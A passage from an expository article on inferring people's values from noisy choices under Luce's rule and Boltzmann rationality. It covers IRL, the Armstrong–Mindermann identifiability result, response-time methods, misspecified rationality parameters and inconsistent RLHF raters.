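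*Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) goes further and explains choice without values. In its theory, people remember which options were acceptable on earlier menus and rely most on the menus that overlap with the present one. A new option can then change the odds between two others by bringing different memories to mind. A learner using this theory would need to know the person's history as well as their choices, and would have no fixed list of values to infer.

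### How large are the departures?

In the studies that Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed, the attraction effect gave the target between about 53% and 63% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. In a Boltzmann-rational model where the two options are equally good, adding between 0.12 and 0.53 to the target's β × value would have the same effect.

An effect of that size matters most when the person was nearly indifferent. Adding 0.53 turns an even choice into 63% against 37%, but it only raises an 88% chance to 93%. The second change is probably even smaller in practice, because experiments have found that the attraction effect weakens as the gap in value between the target and competitor grows. A learner that ignores decoys may therefore rank two close options in the wrong order, but is unlikely to mistake a bad option for a good one.

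Near-copies can shift the odds more, even though they don't violate regularity. If people treat the buses as one option, *n* identical buses change the odds between the train and any one of them by a factor of *n*, or log(*n*) in units of β × value. For ten buses that is 2.3, more than four times the largest of those average attraction effects, and the shift keeps growing without limit as buses are added. Menus with this many near-copies are unusual in shops but common in machine learning, where a robot may have thousands of almost identical movements to choose from and a language model can phrase one answer in many ways.

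Luce's rule is safest when the options are all about equally different from one another and none is plainly worse than another. It is also safe when the menu hardly changes, since IIA only restricts how choices on different menus relate. Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp (2014), in *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*, compared the multinomial logit and the probit with a model that allows for context effects. In their first study, people chose among consumer products that the experimenters hadn't selected to tell the models apart, and all three models predicted choices about equally well. The context-sensitive model predicted choices better than the other two in the second study, where the experimenters had designed the menus to tell the models apart.

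## How are values inferred from noisy choices, and what can choices not reveal?

Luce's rule gives the probability of each choice from a person's values. A learner has to work in the opposite direction, inferring how much a person wants each option from what they choose. The learner usually calculates how probable the observed choices would be under each possible set of values, and favours the values that make those choices most probable.

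### Running the rule backwards

Suppose someone chooses between A and B ten times and picks A eight times. If p is their chance of picking A on each occasion, the probability of their sequence of answers is

p^8 × (1 − p)^2

Statisticians call this the likelihood of p. It is highest at p = 0.8, where the odds of A against B are 4 to 1. Under Boltzmann rationality those odds equal exp(β × gap in value), so the estimated gap is

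gap = log(4) / β

which is 1.39 if β = 1 and 0.69 if β = 2.

With ten choices and β = 1, the 95% uncertainty range for the gap runs from about −0.16 to 2.94, so B could still be slightly better. If the person had picked A 80 times out of 100, the estimate would be the same, but the range would run only from 0.90 to 1.88.

If the person picks A all ten times, the method gives an infinite estimate, because a larger gap always makes the record more probable. Bayes' rule avoids this. The learner gives each possible gap a probability before seeing any choices, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for a learner who considers only three possible gaps, equally likely at first, with β = 1.

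| Possibility | Before | After 8 of 10 for A | After 10 of 10 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better by 1 | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| A and B are equally good | 33% | 14% | 2% |
| B is better by 1 | 33% | 0.2% | 0.004% |

### Why mistakes help

A person who never makes mistakes picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 0.01 or by 100. A learner can infer the order of this person's preferences but not their strength. Someone who sometimes picks the worse option also reveals something about strength, because under Luce's rule the frequency of mistakes depends on how much better the other option is.

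In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that choices can fail to reveal the values of people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different genres of film. At first they assume only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. If such a person picks the same option every time, they might like only that option, or they might like all the options equally. The behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate of the person's values must stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. The observer can still do well at finding the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person picked last.

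The result changes if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and their own estimates of the options approach the true values. The learner can then use the formula

value of A = (log of A's share of choices − average log share across the menu) / β + constant

With shares of 67%, 24% and 9% and β = 1, the part before the constant is about 1, 0 and −1. These are the earlier example's values of 2, 1 and 0, each reduced by 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method falls towards zero as choices accumulate, though the guarantee is weaker when the person rarely picks one of the options. They also acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule poorly describes people's limited abilities, because following it exactly would require knowing the values exactly.

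Both too much noise and too little make it hard to estimate how much better one option is than another. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and a learner who knows β sees 100 choices. At β = 0.1 the choices are almost coin flips, and the estimated gap has a standard error of about 2. At β = 1 the standard error is 0.23. The standard error is smallest, at 0.15, near β = 2.4, where the person picks the worse option about 8% of the time. At β = 5 there is an even chance that the 100 choices contain no mistakes, in which case the learner can't put an upper limit on the gap.

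These inferences require the learner to know how the error rate depends on the gap in value between the options. If people err at a constant rate, choosing A 8 times out of 10 shows only that A is probably better. Whether the learner assumes a logistic or probit curve also matters. If someone picks A 399 times out of 400, the logistic curve implies a gap of 6.0, while a probit curve scaled to match it at a gap of 1 implies 4.6.

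### What commuters reveal about time and money

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden turned this kind of inference into a standard tool of econometrics. He split each option's value into features, so that choices by people with different menus could all help to estimate the same few numbers. For a journey to work, the value might be

value = −(a × minutes) − (b × dollars)

where a and b are the weights that commuters place on time and money. Some commuters can save ten minutes by paying a dollar more and others can save thirty, and the learner looks for the weights that make all their choices most probable together.

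Raising the weight on minutes increases the likelihood if the model predicts more travelling time than people choose, and lowers it if the model predicts less. At the best estimate, the predicted average of each feature therefore equals the observed average. The likelihood also has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, so a computer that keeps adjusting the weights to increase it will reach the best ones, if the data determine them.

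Suppose the estimates are β × a = 0.05 and β × b = 0.25. Dividing the first by the second cancels the unknown β and gives 0.2, which means a commuter would pay 20 cents to save a minute, or $12 to save an hour. Economists can therefore estimate how much money people's time is worth to them without knowing how noisy their choices are.

Splitting values into features also lets a learner predict choices involving options that don't exist yet. McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area before its BART rail system opened. In his Nobel lecture, he reported that they had forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and that it actually carried 6.2%. He added that they had been lucky to come so close. Such a forecast also relies on IIA, so it could easily have gone wrong if BART had closely resembled an existing option.

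### From journeys to trajectories

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls it the defining challenge of econometrics to determine whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains machines to maximise a reward, have usually taken the reward as given. They face the econometricians' problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they have to infer the reward from someone's behaviour.

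The simplest method treats a whole trajectory as one option. Suppose a robot sees a person walk to the door. The person could have crossed a rug in 4 steps, walked around it in 6, or taken a long way in 10. Each step lowers their reward by 1. To infer whether they also mind stepping on the rug, the robot considers two possible extra penalties for crossing it, 0 and 4. With β = 1, Luce's rule gives the following.

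| | Across the rug | Around it | The long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Extra cost of 4 | 12% | 87% | 1.6% |

If the two possibilities start out equally likely, seeing the person walk around the rug raises the probability that they mind the rug from 50% to 88%. One walk can be this informative because the robot can also learn from the routes the person didn't take.

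In realistic tasks, people choose among a huge number of options. A walk of only ten steps, with four possible directions at each, has more than a million possible trajectories, and Luce's rule requires summing the strengths of all of them. Jeon and colleagues note that the full Bayesian calculation is often impossible in practice, so researchers approximate it or look only for the reward with the highest likelihood.

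Another version of the method treats each step as a separate choice and values it by the rewards it leads to later. The two versions can make different predictions. Suppose a person at a fork can go left, where one route leads to the door, or right, where ten routes that are just as good do. A robot that treats each route as an option predicts that the person will go right 10 times out of 11, while a robot that values each direction by its best route predicts an even split.

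### Treating a push as a choice

People also reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm away or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues propose treating all such behaviour as Boltzmann-rational choice. The robot's designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each action corresponds to, since the reward applies only to the robot's trajectories.

| What the person does | Menu | What each option stands for |
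|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping at that point, or carrying on as planned |
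| Gives an instruction | Everything they could have said | A random trajectory that fits the words |

Once the designer has filled in these details, the robot can combine all the evidence by multiplying likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two trajectories that both reach the goal, their choice can show that they dislike the robot crossing the rug, but not that they care about the goal. A demonstration can show both, because the person could have demonstrated a trajectory that ended somewhere else. A correction shows less about the goal than a demonstration does, because every trajectory the person could have produced by pushing the arm would still have ended at the goal.

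In its simplest form, the scheme also treats doing nothing as a choice. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be 2 units better or 2 units worse than stopping. At β = 1, if the person pressed the off switch, the robot would infer that the plan was worse, with odds of 7.4 to 1. If they didn't press it, the robot would infer with the same odds that the plan was better, even if the person was in the next room and hadn't noticed what it was doing. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the robot has to guess which options the person was choosing from, a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong reward.

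### Do people infer each other's preferences this way?

People constantly infer what others want from what they do, and psychologists have tested whether this works by something like Bayesian inference. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed participants animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible goals, and asked which goal it was heading for. They compared the participants' judgements with those of models that inferred the goal from the figure's movements by assuming it planned its route approximately rationally.

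The models matched participants' judgements closely, but how well each model fitted depended on its assumptions about goals. For example, a figure might walk towards one goal and then turn towards another. A model that assumes a single fixed goal can only explain this path as a poor route to that goal, whereas participants readily concluded that the figure had changed goals.

In *People Learn Other People's Preferences Through Inverse Decision-Making* (2017), Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp showed participants 47 choices that other people had made and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Luce's rule implies that some choices should be much stronger evidence than others. If someone takes a bag that contains only a toffee and leaves a bag with three other sweets, they probably like toffee a lot. But if they take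 a bag with a toffee and three other sweets and leave an empty one, they might not care about toffee at all. The participants' rankings agreed with a model that made such inferences.

In another experiment, Jern and his co-authors found that participants didn't expect the people they were judging to maximise value perfectly. Ordinary observers therefore seem to allow for noise, as a learner using Luce's rule does. These experiments show that people infer values in roughly this way, but they can't show that the inferences are correct, because the model and the human judges could agree and both be wrong about what the chooser wanted.

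### The missing scale

Choices determine only the product β × value, and only up to an additive constant. The commuter example took a ratio within one set of estimates, so β cancelled. It does not cancel when a learner compares the size of estimates across people, because β may differ between them.

Suppose Ann picks tea over coffee 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time. If both have β = 1, Ann values tea over coffee by 2 and Ben by 1. But if Ann has β = 2, the gap is 1 for both and Ann is just more consistent. If a machine has to give the last cup of tea to whoever would benefit more, their choices alone don't show who that is. A machine that assumed the same β for everyone would systematically favour people who choose more consistently.

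Including money in the choices doesn't solve this. If Ann would pay a dollar to have tea instead of coffee and Ben would pay 50 cents, the learner knows how much each preference is worth in dollars, but a dollar may matter more to Ben. Even for one person, the learner has to assume that β stays the same between questions. If Ann is tired when she chooses between films, her choices will be noisier, and the learner will underestimate how strongly she prefers one film to another compared with her preferences between drinks.

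Because the constant is unknown, a learner also can't tell whether someone who picks one job over another 88% of the time loves both or hates both. Adding the option of taking neither can show whether the person wants either job, but only compared with unemployment.

### The same behaviour with the opposite values

In the scale problem, β is positive. If the learner allows it to be negative, even the direction of a person's preferences becomes uncertain. In the earlier menu, the values were 2, 1 and 0. A person with those values and β = 1 has the same choice probabilities as a person with values −2, −1 and 0 and β = −1, because the two minus signs cancel in β × value. But the second person likes the third option best and usually picks the first, which they like least.

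Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem extends well beyond Luce's rule. They model a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and only has to work out which planner and reward produced that behaviour.

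Any reward at all can fit, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. More specifically, the following pairs fit whatever a person does:

- The person values nothing, and their planner produces their behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational, and the only thing they value is doing exactly what they do in each situation.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and doing exactly what they do is the only thing they dislike.

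For any sensible explanation of a person's choices, there is an opposite one that reverses both the reward and the planner. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing. Watching the person in more situations can resolve some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, which remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

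Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when too many fit, fails too. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any explanation that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so adding a short instruction to a program for the explanation turns it into a program for the behaviour. Each of the three strange explanations in the list can be built from the behaviour with only a few more instructions, so all three must be almost as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the opposite is almost exactly as simple as the original.

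The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was a single character, but only if they already knew the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof requires only that the language can briefly express operations like reversing a sign, as ordinary languages can.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the amount people would pay for various goods changed after they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates this effect from what people really want must contain information about both.

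Evidence beyond people's choices doesn't obviously help. Natural selection doesn't favour a creature that values food and pursues it over one that values hunger and always does the opposite of what it values, because both eat equally well. Asking people what they want doesn't help either if the learner treats their answers as more behaviour, because an anti-rational person who values hunger would say that they like food. The theorem doesn't cover brain measurements, which go beyond behaviour, but a researcher would still need a reason to equate a brain signal with what the person values.

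### Stating the assumptions

The practical reply is to make an explicit assumption about rationality, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what should count as a reasonable choice and can't come from observation alone. In their view, people who judge one another's motives must already share some of these assumptions, since the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines.

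Much of the problem goes away if the learner makes the weak assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It can then reject explanations in which the person is anti-rational or values nothing, but not the one in which the person is perfectly rational and values only behaving exactly as they do. A machine that accepted this explanation would conclude that the person never makes mistakes, and it could do no more for them than copy what they do.

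To exclude that explanation as well, the learner has to restrict what people can value. McFadden's commuters care about minutes and dollars, and the person crossing the room cares about steps and the rug. With few enough features, no reward can fit every detail of someone's behaviour, so the learner has to treat the rest as noise. Luce's rule then adds a specific assumption about that noise. Inference from noisy choices can therefore work, but the theorem shows that it depends on assumptions the choices can't confirm, and a learner with wrong assumptions can be confidently wrong. Some researchers try to learn people's biases from data as well, but they still have to assume something about how rational people are.

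People also disagree about which assumptions are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A designer who writes normative assumptions into a machine therefore takes a position on unsettled questions, and saying so openly at least lets others object.

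### What response times add

Economists face a milder version of the problem even when they assume that people always pick the option they value more at that moment. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out that choices reveal no preferences unless the researcher also assumes something about the distribution of the noise. Someone may pick A 60% of the time because A is usually slightly better, yet value B more on average because B is much better the other 40% of the time.

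In a 2018 working version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person choosing between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The person values m dollars at m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next. The person takes the certain dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the gamble's average value is 0.05 higher than the dollar's, because the gamble is worth much more than the dollar when α is large.

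This particular reversal depends on the scale. If we instead measure the gamble by the certain payment the person would find equally attractive at the time, its value averages about 88 cents, so the certain dollar is better on average. The example still shows that the option chosen most often needn't have the higher average value, but which option has the higher average may depend on the units.

Response times can help because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. If the person's rare choices of B come from moments when B is far ahead, those choices should be fast. Suppose that speed depends only on the size of the momentary gap, and in the same way for both options. Every time limit then corresponds to some size of gap, v. The choices of A made within the limit are the occasions when A was ahead by at least v, and the choices of B made within the limit are the occasions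 when B was ahead by at least v. The average gap in favour of A is the sum over all sizes of

P(A is ahead by more than v) − P(B is ahead by more than v)

If the person has chosen A at least as often as B by every time limit, A must be at least as good as B on average. The researcher can conclude this without knowing the shape of the noise or how much faster the person chooses when the gap in value is larger.

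In the lottery example, the certain dollar is never ahead by more than 0.83, while the gamble is sometimes ahead by as much as 2.31. Half of the person's gamble choices are therefore faster than any of their dollar choices. The test is inconclusive here because the dollar fails it at short time limits and the gamble fails it at long ones. But a researcher who assumed symmetrical noise would conclude that the dollar had the higher average value.

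Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test gives the correct preference for every pair when the noise is symmetrical, as it is in the logit and probit models for pairs. It also does so in the drift-diffusion model. With symmetrical noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options that the person has never compared. If someone picks C over A slowly and C over B quickly, then C is probably only a little better than A but much better than B, so A is better than B.

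Suppose a person chooses C over A with probability p, and the average gap is g. Because the noise is symmetrical around g, a gap above 2g is exactly as likely as a gap below zero, which has probability 1 − p. So the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of C are those with a gap above 2g, and the slowest of these shows how long the person takes when the gap is exactly 2g. If the person chooses C 80% of the time, the researcher should use the time within which they made the fastest quarter of those choices. If they choose C 60% of the time, it should be the fastest two-thirds. Comparing average times instead could give the wrong answer.

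There is good evidence that close decisions take longer. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* describes an experiment in which people chose between one amount of money now and another later. The researchers estimated how much people discounted the future, once from their choices and once from their response times alone, and the two estimates were nearly identical. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, cite similar evidence from outside the laboratory. For example, journal editors take longer over papers of borderline quality, and eBay sellers' response times depend on how good an offer seems.

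Speed can also depend on things other than value. If people habitually say yes, they may do so quickly even when they are almost indifferent, and researchers using the test would mistake habit for strong preference. Benkert and colleagues show which conclusions hold under weaker assumptions about speed. To establish which option is better on average, researchers can assume that speed depends on the gap in the same way for both answers. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use response times to study preferences in surveys, and their method also estimates this kind of bias so that researchers can correct for it.

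Response times can also help explain why Ann chooses more consistently than Ben. In the earlier model of evidence accumulation, doubling the threshold raised the chance of choosing the better option from 77% to 92%, but decisions took about three times as long. Keeping the original threshold and doubling the strength of each piece of evidence would also raise the chance to 92%, but decisions would be slightly faster than before. So Ann should be slower than Ben if she is more consistent because she is more cautious, and faster if it is because the difference between tea and coffee is clearer to her. This comparison works only if Ann and Ben take equally long over each step.

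But response times can't rule out the anti-rational person. If we reversed all of someone's momentary values and they always picked the option with the lower value, the gap between any two options would stay the same size, so they would make the same choices at the same speed.

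## What happens when the learner misjudges how noisy the choices are?

To infer values with the Boltzmann rule, a learner has to assume something about β, and machine-learning researchers have often set it to 1. This can be harmless, because choices depend only on β × value. If the person's β is 2, a learner that assumes 1 will infer gaps in value twice as large as the true ones, but it will still rank the options correctly and predict the person's choices.

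A wrong β is harmless only if the same β governs every choice and nothing else fixes the scale of the values. For the robot that watched someone walk to the door, the scale was fixed, because it assumed that each step lowered a route's value by 1. Suppose that stepping on the rug lowers the value by 4 for this person, and that their β is 1. Walking around the rug takes two extra steps, so it is better by 2, and the person does it 88% of the time when the only other route is across. The robot's estimate of how much they mind the rug, given that 88%, depends on the β it assumes.

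| β the robot assumes | Inferred advantage of walking around | Inferred cost of the rug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

A robot that assumes β = 0.5 will take five extra steps to avoid the rug, which the person would think a waste. A robot that assumes β = 5 will cross the rug to save three steps, which the person would mind. Watching more walks of the same kind only makes each robot more confident in its wrong estimate of how much the person minds the rug. Watching the person choose between two bare routes of different lengths would help, because the robot already knows what those routes are worth and could work out β from how often the person takes the longer one.

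### How far should one choice move the learner?

With only a few choices to learn from, a learner relies on its prior beliefs, and the β it assumes determines how far each choice shifts those beliefs. Suppose either A is better by 1 or B is better by 1, and the person picks A. That choice multiplies the odds that A is better by exp(β), which is about 148 if the learner assumes β is 5 and about 1.65 if it assumes β is 0.5.

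Suppose the learner gains 1 by giving the person the option they prefer and loses 10 by giving them the other. If the person's true β is 0.5, they pick the worse option 38% of the time. A learner who assumes β = 5 is more than 99% sure after a single choice, so it acts at once. It expects to gain 0.93 but loses 3.15 on average. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the true β is 5 and the learner assumes 0.5, it keeps asking until the person has chosen one option five more times than the other, so it needs about five questions when one would have been enough.

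Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations. A robot had to cross a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, and a simulated person attached a reward to each colour. The robot inferred these rewards from five demonstrations by the person, five comparisons of trajectories, or five choices of where it should stop. Beforehand, it could estimate β by watching the person pursue four known rewards, five times each. All the possible rewards had the same overall size, so the robot couldn't compensate for an error in β by scaling the rewards up or down.

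Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot missed by acting on the reward it inferred. Robots that estimated β did about as well as robots that knew it. Robots that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than that, but hardly any worse when the person was more consistent. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to guess low.

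That advice is about behaviour rather than values. When the robot underestimated β, the rewards it inferred were further from the true ones, even though its regret barely rose. Ghosal and colleagues say this happens because adding a constant to every reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged. A low guess for β is less safe for an economist who wants the values themselves, or for a robot that will later weigh the rug against a longer detour.

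They also offer three mathematical results to explain the asymmetry. One is that the learner grows more confident as its assumed β rises. Another is that a high assumed β makes a single mistake count heavily against the true reward. If the person picks an option that is worse than the best one by d, the learner assigns that choice a probability of at most exp(−β × d) under the true reward. With two options that differ by 1, the probability of a mistake is 38% at β = 0.5 and 0.7% at β = 5.

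The remaining result is that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among those that make their choices most probable, whatever β the learner assumes. This can't be right as stated. Suppose someone always picks A over B, and A is better by 0.1. At β = 1, a gap of 0.1 makes that choice 52% probable, while a gap of 1 makes it 73% probable, so the wrong gap fits better. The proof leaves out the denominator in Luce's rule and compares only the strength of the chosen option. A weaker claim does hold for pairs, which is that the true reward always fits a perfect chooser better than any reward that puts the two options in the wrong order. That is enough to explain why guessing β too low does little damage to behaviour when the person is consistent.

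### Which question is worth asking?

A learner that can choose its questions also needs β to decide what to ask. Suppose a robot wants to know whether someone prefers X or Y. The one they prefer is worth 2 to them, the other is worth 0, and 98 further options are worth 1 whichever they prefer. If β = 1 and the person can demonstrate any of the hundred options, they pick X or Y only 3% of the time, so the robot usually learns nothing. If the robot offers just X and Y, the person picks their favourite 88% of the time. With β = 10, they would demonstrate their favourite from the full hundred more than 99% of the time. The demonstration would work equally well if any of the hundred might be the favourite, but a comparison of two options would usually leave the favourite out.

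Ghosal and colleagues found that in their grid, the robot learned more from comparisons when the person was noisy and more from demonstrations when the person was consistent, even if β was the same for both types of feedback. This counts against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons regardless of how noisy the person is.

In practice β probably differs between kinds of feedback, since steering a robot is harder than saying which of two routes looks better. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three lost a lot by choosing the wrong questions. In another simulation, the robot assumed β was 10 when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and it lost more by reading too much into the answers.

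Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people. The participants used arrow keys to steer a marker across the grid. It moved six steps a second and kept sliding if they did nothing. They also compared pairs of routes with no time limit. For each of five rewards, the experimenters told participants how much each colour earned. They estimated β from four of the rewards and tested the inference on the fifth. Using the estimated β instead of assuming β = 1 improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The evidence for an improvement was strongest when the robot could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison (p = 0.0001).

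The study's 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence. The researchers also made the steering difficult on purpose. A harder problem is that this way of estimating β requires people to pursue an assigned reward, and they may be more or less noisy when pursuing what they want themselves. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β without such a calibration. Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who made systematic errors, such as short-sighted ones, though usually less than knowing their bias did.

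### When some choices are noisier than others

If the noise differs between choices, no single β is right, and a learner who assumes one can get even the order of the options wrong. Suppose a careful judge with β = 3 compares X with a reference answer. X is better by 1, and the judge chooses it 95% of the time. A careless judge with β = 1 compares Y with the same reference. Y is better by 2, and this judge chooses it 88% of the time. A learner who assumes the same β for both judges will rank X above Y, whatever that β is, and more data will make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

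Having both judges assess both answers solves this. The careful judge would choose X 95% of the time and Y 99.8%, and the careless one would choose X 73% of the time and Y 88%, so Y comes out ahead even if the learner pools their choices. Assigning judges at random has the same effect on average. Neither method helps when the noise comes from the answers. If Y is long and technical, every judge may be noisier about Y than about X. It would then be better to have judges compare X with Y directly, which gives the right order as long as the noise doesn't favour either answer.

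Economists and marketing researchers met this problem when they compared surveys. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that the noisier of two surveys will give smaller estimates even if everyone's tastes are identical, and proposed a test for telling noise from taste. Suppose one survey of commuters gives weights of 0.05 per minute and 0.25 per dollar, and a second gives 0.10 and 0.50. Both weights are twice as large in the second survey, so β may be twice as high there, and both groups would pay 20 cents to save a minute. If the second survey had given 0.10 and 0.25, no difference in β could explain the results, and its commuters would have to care more about time relative to money. To test whether tastes differ, a researcher can fit one set of weights to both surveys, with a single multiplier on all the weights for one of them, and check whether separate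 weights fit significantly better.

Some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is really variety in β. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model that allows for both, so all of a person's weights can rise or fall together while individual weights also vary. The paper compares this model with simpler ones on ten data sets.

A researcher who allows the level of noise to differ between groups can wrongly conclude that they have the same preferences. People who choose at random have β = 0, and zero times any set of weights is zero, so their choices are compatible with any preferences. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, confirmed that this mistake could happen by simulating 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group had real preferences and the other chose at random. They recommend that researchers report each group's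 noise level along with weights rescaled to match it, so that readers can see when a group's choices provide almost no evidence of its preferences.

Noise can also vary from moment to moment in one person's behaviour. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes letting β depend on the state, so that someone can be precise in open space and clumsy in a tight corner. With data from only one person, a learner can't tell whether that person steps on a rug because they are clumsy there or because they don't mind stepping on it. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who pursue the same goal but are clumsy in different places. The paper reports only preliminary results from a small grid, where the simulated people followed the model exactly, and Lerner had not yet run the planned experiments.

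### Estimating who is noisy

The people whose judgements train language models are often inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to very similar items, using two collections of ratings on 100-point scales. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one collection and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. People's demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a learner can't screen for it in advance and has to measure it from repeated answers.

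Less consistent raters also rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction. But some of the difference could come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything 100 can hardly be inconsistent, and random errors about a very harmful prompt can only lower its rating.

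According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of such training, a common remedy is to give each judge their own β. If several judges compare the same options, a learner can estimate the values and every judge's β together. A judge whose choices follow the joint ranking closely, with mistakes only between options of similar value, gets a high β. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) does this for language models that act as judges. An older method, Crowd-BT, instead gives each judge a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of the right answer. That suits people who click at random or try to mislead, but language models seldom do either, and vary mainly in how small a difference in quality they can detect. *Who can we trust?* (2026) also gives each model its own β, and checks the resulting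 rankings against human scores. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates how reliable each individual verdict is without knowing the right answer.

Methods that rely on agreement can mistake a shared error for reliability. If two judges favour long answers and a third judges on merit, the third will look noisy. In matters of taste, someone with unusual preferences will look noisy too. The learner also has to know who made each judgment. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable people during training. One of its two data sets didn't identify them, so the researchers had to use each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for the person.

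A person may also be reliable on one question and not on the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every comparison. They had a language model estimate the probability that the chosen answer reflected a reasoning error, and moved β towards 0 if an error seemed likely and towards 1 otherwise. They tested this on questions designed to provoke such errors, with simulated labels that favoured the wrong answer three times out of four. A model trained with β = 1 gave the right answer 1.8% of the time, and other fixed values of β did no better. A model trained with a separate β for each comparison was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before this training.

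Every fixed β fails, as the harmless case would lead us to expect, because changing β equally for all comparisons doesn't change which answer the labels favour. To outweigh three wrong labels, the right one needs a β more than three times as large as theirs. The success depends on the language model that detects the errors, which is in effect another judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of error that the model detected more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four where it did little better than guessing.

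Once a learner has estimates of β, it can use them to decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that the learner knows each person's β and has it ask the person whose answer would be most informative. That needn't be the most consistent person, who may make too few mistakes to show how much better one option is than another. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) adds that some people's time costs more than others', and found that a learner did better if it chose both whom to ask and when.

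The learner may also be able to reduce the noise by telling people what to look at. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns how to carry a mug of coffee from demonstrations and infers which features people attended to. If they kept the mug away from the laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to a person, the robot discards what it inferred about that distance. It then shows people two trajectories that differ in how close the mug comes to the person, and asks them to focus on that feature when they choose. The model gives each feature its own β on each question. In simulations with few questions, discarding the unreliable inferences improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method. In a user study, discarding these inferences and explaining which feature to focus on each improved what the robot learned, and the two worked better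 together.

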